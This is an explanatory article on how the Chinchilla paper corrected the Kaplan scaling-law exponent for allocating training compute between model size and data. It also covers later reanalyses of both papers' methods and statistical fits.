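# How the Chinchilla paper corrected the Kaplan scaling laws, and what the error means for AI forecasts

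## What the two papers predicted

A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a language model will perform from its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the computing power used to train it. Researchers obtain the formula by training many small models and fitting a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to models so expensive that a developer can usually train them only once.

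Two papers shaped how developers plan large training runs. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that developers should use most of any increase in computing power to train larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, and that the largest models of the day were far too large for the computing power used to train them. Researchers usually call the second work the Chinchilla paper, after the model DeepMind trained to test the prediction. The disagreement also matters outside engineering, because many forecasts of AI progress start from projected computing power and use scaling laws to translate it into capability.

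### The quantities and the problem

A language model predicts how a text continues. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text the model has not seen and measured in nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats per token. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of about 10.8. No model can reach a loss of zero, because human writing is not fully predictable.

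Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and their count, N, is the model's size. D is the number of tokens in training. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). These three are tied together by simple accounting. To process one token, the computer multiplies and adds once for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, or four more. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token:

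C ≈ 6 × N × D

The scaling laws in both papers are mostly power laws, which have the form y = k × x^b. Multiplying x by a given factor multiplies y by the same amount wherever one starts, and the exponent b sets that amount. For instance, Kaplan and colleagues found that with ample data, each doubling of the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope b, which makes extrapolation tempting.

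Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute. This fixes the product of N and D but not the split between them, so a model twice as large can train on only half as much text. A very small model lacks the capacity to capture the patterns in its data, while a very large one uses up the compute before it has trained on enough text. The compute-optimal pair of N and D lies between these extremes, where the loss is lowest.

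Both teams assumed that the best N grows as a power of compute, N ∝ C^a. Since N × D is proportional to C, the best D must grow as C^(1−a). Most of the disagreement is therefore about the value of the allocation exponent, a.

### The 2020 answer: mostly larger models

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors. The team left those out because the trends looked cleaner without them. They trained the models on WebText2, which has about 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up.

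Most runs lasted 250,000 updates on batches of about half a million tokens, or some 131 billion tokens counting repeats. They also shared a learning-rate schedule, which sets how large each update should be. The learning rate rose over the first 3,000 updates (the warmup) and then fell to zero along a cosine curve.

In the Kaplan paper, larger models reached any given loss after fewer updates and less text than smaller ones. A developer who cares only about compute should therefore train a large model and stop early, at a loss roughly 10% above the level it would eventually reach. The best model size N for each amount of compute C followed N ∝ C^0.73, which leaves D ∝ C^0.27 for the number of training tokens D.

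As Hoffmann and colleagues restate the Kaplan result, ten times the compute calls for a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times the data. A thousandfold increase in compute would call for a model about 155 times larger but only 6.5 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues summarized their advice: "Big models may be more important than big data."

Kaplan et al. also found that a developer can miss the best model size by a little without needing much more compute. They estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. This also makes the best size hard to locate, since models of quite different sizes perform almost equally well.

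OpenAI acted on the advice within months. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, cited the analysis as the reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". The 3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 was almost ten times the size of RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model, but took about the same compute to train. The full GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Other developers then built models with more parameters but trained them on roughly the same number of tokens.

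| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

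Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG were each trained on less text than had been collected for them, so a shortage of text does not explain the pattern. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that Gopher's 300 billion training tokens were only 12.8% of its dataset. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) reports a dataset of 339 billion tokens and a training run that stopped after 270 billion. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes the tokens-per-parameter ratios of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which used 1.44, as close to what the 2020 laws recommended.

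### The 2022 answer: three methods

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from about 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and over 400 billion tokens. They counted all parameters, including embeddings. They also trained each model size for several different lengths and matched the decline of the learning rate to the length of each run. They thought the 2020 paper's single long schedule had made short runs look worse than necessary. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) and *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) later attributed more of the difference between the two papers' results to other causes, including the omitted embedding parameters and the length of the warmup.

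The team estimated the allocation exponent, a, in three ways, one of which used the envelope of the training curves. For each model size they made four runs, the longest 16 times the length of the shortest, and tracked how the loss fell as each run used more compute. They smoothed the resulting curves and plotted them together. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the lowest curve and recorded the size of that model and the number of tokens it had seen. A power law relating these model sizes to compute gave a = 0.50.

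Another method, equal-compute profiles (or IsoFLOP profiles), uses only the final loss of each run. The team chose nine compute budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 FLOP. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, each on just enough tokens to use up the budget. When final loss is plotted against the logarithm of model size, the runs for each budget form a valley, because the smallest models lack capacity and the largest lack data. The team fitted a parabola to each valley to find the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to the nine sizes, which gave an exponent of a = 0.49. The same procedure gave 0.50 on C4, a public collection of web text, and 0.53 on computer code from GitHub, so the result does not seem to depend much on the kind of text.

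The profiles are popular because they are simple. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among their users, but also shows that the parabolas introduce biases. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) takes 235 data points from the Chinchilla experiments, finds the optimum at seven compute levels and gets 0.51.

The remaining method fits one formula to the final losses of all the runs together:

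L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite model, and B/D^β is the loss added by finite training. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, respectively. A numerical fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The allocation exponent follows from the formula with a little calculus. Since C = 6ND, one can replace D with C/(6N), so that the loss for a given budget depends on N alone:

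L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β

Raising N makes the middle term smaller and the last term larger. At the lowest loss the two effects cancel, so the derivative with respect to N is zero. Setting it to zero and multiplying through by N gives

α × A × N^(−α) = β × B × (6N/C)^β

In words, adding 1% to the model would now lower the loss by exactly as much as adding 1% to the data. Collecting the powers of N on one side gives

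N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) × (C/6)^β

and taking the root of both sides shows that N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). Hence a = β/(α+β), and the matching exponent for data is α/(α+β). If the two penalties shrank at the same rate, the exponent would be exactly one half. In the fit, α is somewhat larger than β, which means that extra parameters remove their penalty faster than extra data removes its own, and data therefore needs the larger share of new compute. Pearce and Song give the constants to more decimal places, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, and these yield a = 0.46. (The rounded values above would yield 0.45.)

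The envelope gave an exponent of 0.50, the profiles 0.49 and the formula 0.46. A later re-analysis corrected the formula's fitting procedure and raised its exponent to 0.51. All of these are well below the Kaplan paper's 0.73.

With an exponent of one half, ten times the compute calls for a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as much data, so the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the resulting rule of thumb that a compute-optimal model needs about 20 tokens per parameter. Under the 2020 exponents, the best ratio would fall by nearly two thirds with each tenfold increase in compute, so no such rule could exist.

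### One budget, several answers

Gopher's training budget, 5.76×10^23 FLOP, shows how far apart the two papers are in practice. The 2020 fit measures compute in petaflop/s-days, units of 8.64×10^19 FLOP, and reads

N = 1.3×10^9 × (C / 8.64×10^19)^0.73

Gopher's budget is about 6,670 of these units. Raising that number to the power 0.73 gives about 619, so the best model would have roughly 800 billion parameters. Dividing the budget by 6N gives about 120 billion tokens.

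This calculation omits an adjustment for batch size. Kaplan and colleagues defined the compute in their formula as the minimum needed with very small batches, and estimated that training at a practical batch size takes about twice that much. Halving C before applying the formula reduces the model to about 485 billion parameters and increases the data to about 200 billion tokens.

| Basis for the allocation | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
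|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, no batch-size adjustment | 800 billion | 120 billion | 0.15 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, with adjustment | 485 billion | 200 billion | 0.4 |
| Gopher as DeepMind trained it | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, envelope | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |

Gopher was too small for its compute budget according to either version of the 2020 fit, but at least four times too large according to the 2022 estimates. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", the 2020 paper, had warned that its laws contradict one another at very large scale and must fail at or before a point it put, very roughly, at 10,000 petaflop/s-days. Gopher's budget is close to that point, and the laws would have been safer to apply at budgets more than a hundred times smaller.

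In the fitted formula with the more precise constants, about 0.05 nats of Gopher's predicted loss come from its finite size and about 0.22 from its finite data. Moving compute from parameters to tokens, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, raises the part due to size to about 0.09 and lowers the part due to data to about 0.14. The predicted loss therefore falls from 1.97 to 1.92.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

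DeepMind trained that model, Chinchilla, using about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues ran both models through largely the same tests.

On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. Its score also beat the 63.4% that 73 competitive forecasters had predicted for the best model in June 2023, more than a year later. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a broad collection of tests for language models, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%, and Gopher did better on only four tasks. Chinchilla also predicted text better in every subset of the Pile, a large and varied text collection. The Chinchilla paper gives this last result less weight, because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text and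 so was more likely to have seen some of the test passages in training.

The smaller model also takes less compute to use, because the compute needed to generate text rises with the number of parameters. This is partly why developers have since trained models on more than 20 tokens per parameter. Czech and colleagues observe that developers now typically overtrain small and medium-sized models on purpose, but often keep the largest models in a family near the compute-optimal ratio.

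The comparison is limited evidence for the new scaling law because it consists of only two runs. DeepMind trained no other models at that scale or at intermediate scales. The two runs also differed in more than their allocation of compute. Chinchilla used a newer optimiser (the procedure that computes the updates), a higher-precision copy of its parameters during training and a slightly different mix of text. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimiser and the extra precision clearly beat Gopher's settings, so some of Chinchilla's lead probably has nothing to do with its size.

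The same paper also reports a smaller, better controlled experiment. At 10^21 FLOP, the best model size is 4.68 billion parameters according to the 2020 fit and 2.86 billion according to the envelope method. The team trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

Both tests support the direction of the correction, but neither can measure the exponent, which describes how the best model size changes with the compute budget. Although a model with 70 billion parameters beat one with 280 billion, one with 40 billion might have done better still. The estimate of about one half for the exponent comes from the hundreds of smaller runs. In the equal-compute profiles, the largest budget was nearly 200 times smaller than Gopher's.

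## Why the Kaplan exponent was too high

Both teams fitted lines to runs far smaller than the models they hoped to plan for, so the gap between 0.73 and about 0.5 must come from how they carried out or measured those runs. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the raw data behind the 2020 results is not public, so later researchers have had to reason from the published formulas or run similar experiments.

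An error changes a fitted exponent only if it varies with compute. If a team recorded every model at half its true size, the line on the logarithmic graph would move down but keep its slope. An error that mostly affects small runs moves one end of the line and so tilts it. Suppose the best model size really grows as C^0.5, or about 32-fold over a thousandfold range of compute. A team that gets the best size right at the top of the range, but estimates it at a fifth of its true value at the bottom, will see growth of about 158-fold and fit an exponent of 0.73. Every explanation researchers have proposed for the high Kaplan exponent involves roughly this kind of error.

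### Schedules that did not match the run

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the Kaplan team's use of a single long learning-rate schedule, with losses measured partway through. A model that had reached 5 billion tokens, for example, was still training at nearly its full learning rate, so its loss was higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended there. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this bias contributed to the Kaplan team's advice to increase model size faster than data.

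Hoffmann and colleagues did not explain how the bias would raise the exponent, but it is likely because the bias is largest in the shortest runs. At a small budget, large models train on the least text, so they would look worse than they should, and the apparent optimum would shift towards smaller models and longer runs. At larger budgets the runs are longer and the bias would fade, so the best model size would seem to grow faster with budget than it does. This argument works only if the bias fades over the range of budgets in the experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a mismatched schedule gives a higher loss, but they did not test whether it changes the exponent.

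The Chinchilla paper also pointed out that most of its models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of the Kaplan models had fewer than 100 million. In the Chinchilla data, the line relating the best model size to compute bent slightly downwards, so fitting only the lower end would give a steeper slope. The paper reported this bend without explaining it.

### Parameters left out of the count

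Pearce and Song offered a cause for such a bend. Kaplan and colleagues had left embedding parameters out of both model size and compute. The number of embedding parameters is roughly the size of the vocabulary times the width of the model (the length of the vector that represents each token). The other parameters number about 12 × layers × width². If developers keep the ratio of width to layers fixed, these other parameters grow as the cube of the width, and the embeddings grow only as their cube root. Writing N for the non-embedding parameters, this gives

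N_total = N + ω × N^(1/3)

Pearce and Song fitted this relation to the model sizes listed in the Chinchilla paper and found ω ≈ 47,500. They then substituted N_total into the Chinchilla loss formula, excluded embeddings from compute too, and calculated the best N for each compute budget.

The result is not a power law, so the exponent depends on where one measures it. In very small models nearly all the parameters are embeddings, and N_total grows only as N^(1/3). The penalty for finite size, A/N_total^α, then shrinks as N^(−α/3). Replacing α with α/3 in the earlier formula a = β/(α+β) gives a = β/(α/3+β), which is about 0.76 with the constants that the research organisation Epoch AI later refitted. In very large models the embeddings become negligible and the exponent returns to 0.51. Between these limits it rises above both of them, as one can see by putting particular sizes into the formula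 that Pearce and Song derived:

| Non-embedding parameters | Total parameters | Share in embeddings | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.7 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 20 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 122 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 1.05 billion | 5% | 0.54 |

To fit a single line to this curve, they simulated training runs for 20 models ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, the range the Kaplan team had used. They applied the envelope method to the simulated runs and found an exponent of 0.78 with Epoch AI's constants and 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants. So even if the Chinchilla formula were exactly right, a team that studied models of these sizes and left embedding parameters out of its counts, as the Kaplan team did, would find an exponent close to 0.73.

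The simulation assumes that the Chinchilla formula is right, so it cannot be evidence for the formula. It also applies the formula to models with under a thousand parameters, although the smallest models in the Chinchilla paper had tens of millions. As a check, Pearce and Song therefore trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters on up to 524 million tokens from a collection of books. They got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Both exponents come from the same training runs, so no difference in training can explain the gap.

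They used models of the same sizes to test learning-rate schedules. With the best learning rate for each model and no decay, the exponent was 0.49. A single decaying run per model, similar to the Kaplan approach, gave 0.46. Six run lengths per model, each with a matching decay as in the Chinchilla approach, gave 0.49. Matching the decay to the run length therefore raised the exponent slightly, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall. A poorly chosen learning rate had a larger effect, with an exponent of 0.58 when all five models used the same rate.

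Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found much the same pattern in transformers with only two layers. When they counted embeddings, the best model size and the best amount of data grew at nearly equal rates. Without embeddings, but with the same learning-rate schedule, the exponent for model size was 0.742. That figure is rough, because the matching exponent for data was 0.386 and the two should add up to about one. They also suggest that schedules may matter more in deeper models.

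### Correcting the Kaplan setup step by step

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, which draws on more than 900 training runs. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. They started with the Kaplan team's batch size, warmup, decay and way of counting, then made corrections one after another.

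| Setup | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter across budgets (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the Kaplan setup | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| With the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| With a shorter warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| With decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| With tuned optimiser settings and no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

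The last layer of a language model turns its final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It has about as many parameters as the embedding matrix, and some models use the same matrix for both. Looking up an embedding takes almost no computation, but the last layer multiplies a vector by the whole matrix for every token. Porian and colleagues suspect that the Kaplan models shared the matrix, and that this is why the Kaplan team left out the last layer's compute along with the embeddings. In the reproduction, leaving out the last layer removes 94% from the measured size of the smallest model and 8% from that of the largest. This is largely the problem that Pearce and Song identified, described in terms of compute.

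The long warmup distorted the estimate of how much text to train on. It lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.57 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. At small budgets, the best amount of text was less than this or close to it, so small models had to train on more text than they otherwise needed to get past the warmup. As budgets grew from there, the best amount of text seemed to grow only slowly, and most of the extra compute seemed better spent on larger models. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters, which made the smallest model's warmup about 300 times shorter.

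Batch size had a similar effect. With half a million tokens in every batch, a small model on a small budget made only a few hundred updates, probably too few to train well, so longer runs looked better than they should have. The team tuned the batch sizes, which ranged from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest, and gave smaller models higher learning rates. For the smaller batches, they also had to change the setting that controls how much the optimiser averages out noise in its estimates. With all the corrections, the fitted law predicted a best model size at Chinchilla's compute budget within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

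These results are strong evidence against decay as the main cause. Matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571, which left most of the remaining gap. The final setup reached 0.497 with a constant learning rate. Matched decay was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to produce the Chinchilla exponent. Decay mattered little because the runs were short. At these budgets the best run never exceeded 10 billion tokens, by which point the Kaplan schedule had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. All the runs that determined the line had missed almost all of the decay, so the missing decay had little effect on its slope.

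Hoffmann and colleagues were right that models train better when the learning-rate decay matches the length of training. In the reproduction, matching the decay lowered the loss, with larger reductions at larger compute budgets. Their explanation also looks better if "schedule" includes the warmup, which Porian and colleagues accept as a possible reading. But the supporting experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues varied only the decay, and later researchers mostly took "schedule" to mean the decay.

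### What the explanations share and where they differ

The accounts start from different exponents. The Kaplan team measured an exponent of 0.88 directly from runs at a fixed batch size, then adjusted for batch size to get the 0.73 they recommended. Porian and colleagues aimed to reproduce the 0.88, while Pearce and Song aimed to explain the 0.73.

Porian and colleagues also reached the adjusted figure, getting 0.717 when they kept their tuned optimiser settings but restored the long warmup and left out the last layer again. Tuning thus lowered the exponent by about 0.12 when it was the only correction and by about 0.10 when it came last. The size of each step in the table therefore depends somewhat on which corrections came before it.

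The accounts agree that what is counted matters a great deal, that learning-rate decay has little effect on the exponent, and that the errors were worst in small models. They disagree about how much other causes contributed. In Pearce and Song's simulation, omitting parameters raises the exponent from about 0.5 to 0.74 or more, which leaves nothing for warmup to explain. In the larger reproduction, the same kind of omission accounts for only about 0.13, and warmup for another 0.10. Part of the difference may come from the range of model sizes. Counted Kaplan's way, the smallest model in the reproduction had 331,000 parameters, whereas the simulation went down to 790. Pearce and Song call the two studies complementary and accept that warmup and other differences probably had some effect, though they expect it to be minor.

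Neither study tested its explanation at the scale where the advice mattered. Pearce and Song used about a thousand times less compute than the Kaplan team. Porian and colleagues roughly matched the Kaplan team's compute but used much less than the Chinchilla experiments. Their largest check was a 901-million-parameter model trained with about 8×10^19 FLOP, about 7,000 times less than Gopher used. They also tuned their settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured the Chinchilla answer, although their own analysis suggests the effect was small. They point out that the problems they found should fade at larger scales, because the last layer becomes a negligible share of the model, a fixed warmup becomes short relative to the run, and the optimiser settings matter less.

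Recent publications only partly reflect these results. The survey of scaling laws in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists the three causes from the larger reproduction. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still attributes the error to extrapolation from early training, before the models had converged. Stopping before convergence does not distinguish the papers well, because Hoffmann and colleagues also concluded that compute-optimal training stops before convergence. The textbook also notes that model size usually excludes the embedding matrix, but does not connect this convention with the error.

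### Whether the error was foreseeable

The 2020 paper already contained several of the clues. Kaplan and colleagues warned that they might have failed to tune a setting that had an important effect on scaling, and that they had not tried higher learning rates for short runs. They tested a range of schedules on a 3-million-parameter model and judged the choice "mostly irrelevant", provided the schedule included a warmup and a final decay. But compute-optimal runs stop long before such a schedule ends. Porian and colleagues also observe that, in one of the 2020 paper's graphs, the best number of updates at many compute budgets is close to or below the 3,000 used for warmup.

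The clearest warning was that two of the paper's own laws contradicted each other. Under the first, the loss with the best allocation of compute falls as C^−0.050. Under the second, the loss with D tokens of text falls as D^−0.095, however large the model. With the recommended allocation, D grows only as about C^0.26, so the data law allows the loss to fall only as about C^−0.03. The loss predicted by the compute law falls faster and eventually drops below what the data law permits. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the two predictions cross at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, with 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They thought these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

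The crossing is at 8.64×10^23 FLOP, with a range from about 10^23 to 10^25. Gopher's training compute was two thirds of the central estimate. Megatron-Turing NLG's was almost exactly equal to it, at about 8.6×10^23 FLOP based on its 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens. The 2020 definition of compute excludes embeddings, which make little difference at this size. Its batch-size adjustment matters more, roughly halving both models' figures and putting Gopher at about a third of the crossing point, but both remain well within the range.

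Interpreting the contradiction would have been harder. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the crossing might mark the point at which a model has learned all the reliable information in text, so that 1.7 nats would be roughly the unpredictability of language itself. The other possibility was that their recipe used too little text. For loss to fall as fast under the data law as under the compute law, D would have to grow as C^(0.050/0.095), or about C^0.53, which leaves an exponent of 0.47 for model size, close to the Chinchilla result. The agreement may be partly luck, since both laws came from experiments with the problems described above. Still, a careful reader in 2020 could have worked out that the advice would become unreliable near 10^24 FLOP, and that too little data was one possible reason. The crossing seemed remote at the time, since the largest model in the study had 1.5 billion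 parameters, but developers reached it about two years later.

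## How sound the Chinchilla fit is

Later experiments that correct the Kaplan setup give an exponent near one half, which supports the Chinchilla result. But the Chinchilla paper's own statistics had a flaw. Its fitted formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, gave a lower exponent than its other two methods. Of the three methods, only the formula predicts a loss for any combination of model size and data, and other researchers have built on its five constants.

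### Refitting the formula from a figure

Hoffmann and colleagues published their training results as plots, without a table. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI recovered many of the results from one of those plots. Each point's position gave a model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss. The plot was a vector graphic, a file that lists the coordinates of every point, so the team could read the positions directly. The colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the accuracy of each loss to about 0.01.

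The team recovered 245 of the 400 or more runs. They excluded five with unusually high losses, all trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and used the Chinchilla paper's procedure to refit the formula to the other 240.

| Constant | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
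| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

(Besiroglu and colleagues list the original exponent as 0.454, although the constants in the table yield 0.456.)

The refit barely changes the penalty for finite model size. It mainly moves part of the loss from the data penalty, which more text can reduce, to the irreducible floor E. At 10 billion tokens, the floor and the data penalty add up to about 2.3 nats in both fits. Finite data accounts for 0.58 nats of this in the original fit and 0.46 in the refit.

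The refitted constants also change the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that it drops from about 70 to about 20, though the exact ratio depends on the compute budget. At Gopher's budget, it drops from 59 to about 18, and the refitted constants recommend 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

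The correction therefore strengthens the paper's main conclusion that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Before the correction, the formula disagreed with the other two methods and with the Chinchilla model itself, so it might not have described the data. The refitted exponent of 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018, is consistent with 0.5 and with both other methods. But all three methods rely on training runs by the same team, so their agreement is a check on the analysis and not a replication of the experiments.

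### Early stopping and rounding

The first sign of a problem was that the Chinchilla paper gave such a narrow interval for a, 0.454 to 0.455. Researchers often estimate such intervals with the bootstrap. They draw runs at random from their data, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, and then refit the formula. They do this thousands of times, and the spread of the answers shows how much the result depends on which runs the data happened to include.

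Besiroglu and colleagues drew 4,000 such samples and found an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times wider than the published one. Statistical uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval 50 times narrower needs 2,500 times as many runs. That would be 600,000 runs instead of 240, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

After the first version of this critique appeared, Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, explained that the team had averaged the fitting error over all runs instead of summing it. The average and the sum have their minimum at the same constants, but with hundreds of runs, the average and its slopes are hundreds of times smaller. The optimiser stops when the slopes fall below a fixed threshold, so it stopped before reaching the minimum. In the bootstrap, it barely moved from its starting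 point for any sample, so the answers were nearly identical, which made the fit look more precise than it was.

Fits of this formula are prone to this kind of failure. Using simulated data, Czech and colleagues found that the fitting error is very sensitive to the exponents α and β but barely sensitive to A and B. Its largest curvature was about 350 billion times its smallest. An optimiser can therefore meet its stopping rule once it has settled the exponents, while A and B are still far from their best values. Czech and colleagues fix this by searching only over α and β and using ordinary linear regression to find the best E, A and B for each pair. This reduces the ratio of curvatures to about 11.

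The Chinchilla paper also made a separate rounding mistake. Its text gives β as 0.28, but comments in its source files give 0.2849. This small difference matters because the formula raises the number of training tokens to the power β. At 10^11 tokens, D^0.0049 is about 1.13, so the rounded exponent makes the data penalty 13% too large, or 0.34 nats instead of 0.30. The error has the same sign for every run, so the formula's predicted losses are consistently too high.

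Besiroglu and colleagues measured the effect of each mistake with the log-likelihood, which is higher when a fit makes the observed data more probable. It was 562 for the rounded constants, 838 for the unrounded ones and 880 for the refit. Rounding thus caused most of the visible misfit, but the remaining gap of 42 is far too large to be chance. Early stopping had the larger effect on the allocation exponent a. Rounding only lowers a from 0.456 to 0.452, while early stopping explains the difference between 0.456 and the refit's 0.513. Rounding does distort the recommended ratio, raising it at Gopher's budget from 59 to about 93 tokens per parameter.

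### How firm the new exponent is

Errors in reading the plot do not explain why Epoch AI's interval is wide. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, used software that reads data from such figures automatically, to three or four significant digits. They recovered 115 runs from a different plot in the Chinchilla paper, the one showing the equal-compute profiles. Their fit gave an exponent of about 0.50, and the interval was still wide, at about 0.045.

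Sun and Xiao could also reproduce the narrow interval by starting the fit for each bootstrap sample from the constants they had already fitted to the full data, which they describe as a common shortcut. Their explanation resembles Borgeaud's, since in both cases every refit ends close to where it began. But a good starting point should not narrow the interval if the optimiser runs until it reaches each sample's own minimum, so the shortcut probably produces the narrow interval only if the optimiser also stops too early. The shortcut also can't explain why the original constants fitted the data poorly. Early stopping explains both the narrow interval and the poor fit, and Borgeaud, who gave that explanation, worked on the original analysis.

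The five runs that Epoch AI set aside are a bigger concern. In the appendix to its reanalysis, Epoch AI repeats the fit with them included and again reports an exponent of 0.512, but the α and β in the same table, 0.345 and 0.452, imply 0.567. Czech and colleagues got similar constants, with exponents between 0.557 and 0.567, when they tested their software on the 217 recovered runs below 10^21 FLOP. They may have kept the same five runs. At Gopher's budget, their constants imply only 6 to 8 tokens per parameter.

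Leaving out the five runs is reasonable, because they had far less text than any sensible plan would use and the formula fits them badly. Still, a few extreme runs can apparently move the exponent by more than its standard error suggests. This makes little practical difference, because losses near the optimum are almost equal. In one of the fits by Czech and colleagues, Chinchilla's actual size and data give a loss only about 0.003 nats above the best possible for the same compute. The optimum is uncertain even without the five runs. Besiroglu and colleagues found their fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOP.

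### Errors in the model sizes

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most favourable assessment of the Chinchilla law. It reports that the sizes listed for 50 models in the Chinchilla paper do not match the layer dimensions listed beside them. The standard parameter count differs from the listed size for every model, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. Counting five attention matrices per layer instead of four gives the listed size for 44 of the 50.

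The team refitted the formula with each of the three sets of sizes, and each time the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio fell by about 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute with the listed sizes, but by only about 0.6 with the standard count, which is closer to the usual rule of a constant ratio.

Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed the level of the best ratio but not its trend, because the constant A absorbed the change. Random errors mainly widened the uncertainty, though large ones also raised the ratio. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters for every model affected the fit more, since it changes small models proportionally more than large ones. With shifts of up to about 40 million parameters, close to the size of the smallest model, α ranged from 0.20 for the largest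 subtraction to 0.48 for the largest addition. With β at about 0.37, roughly where it stayed, the allocation exponent ranges from about 0.65 down to 0.43.

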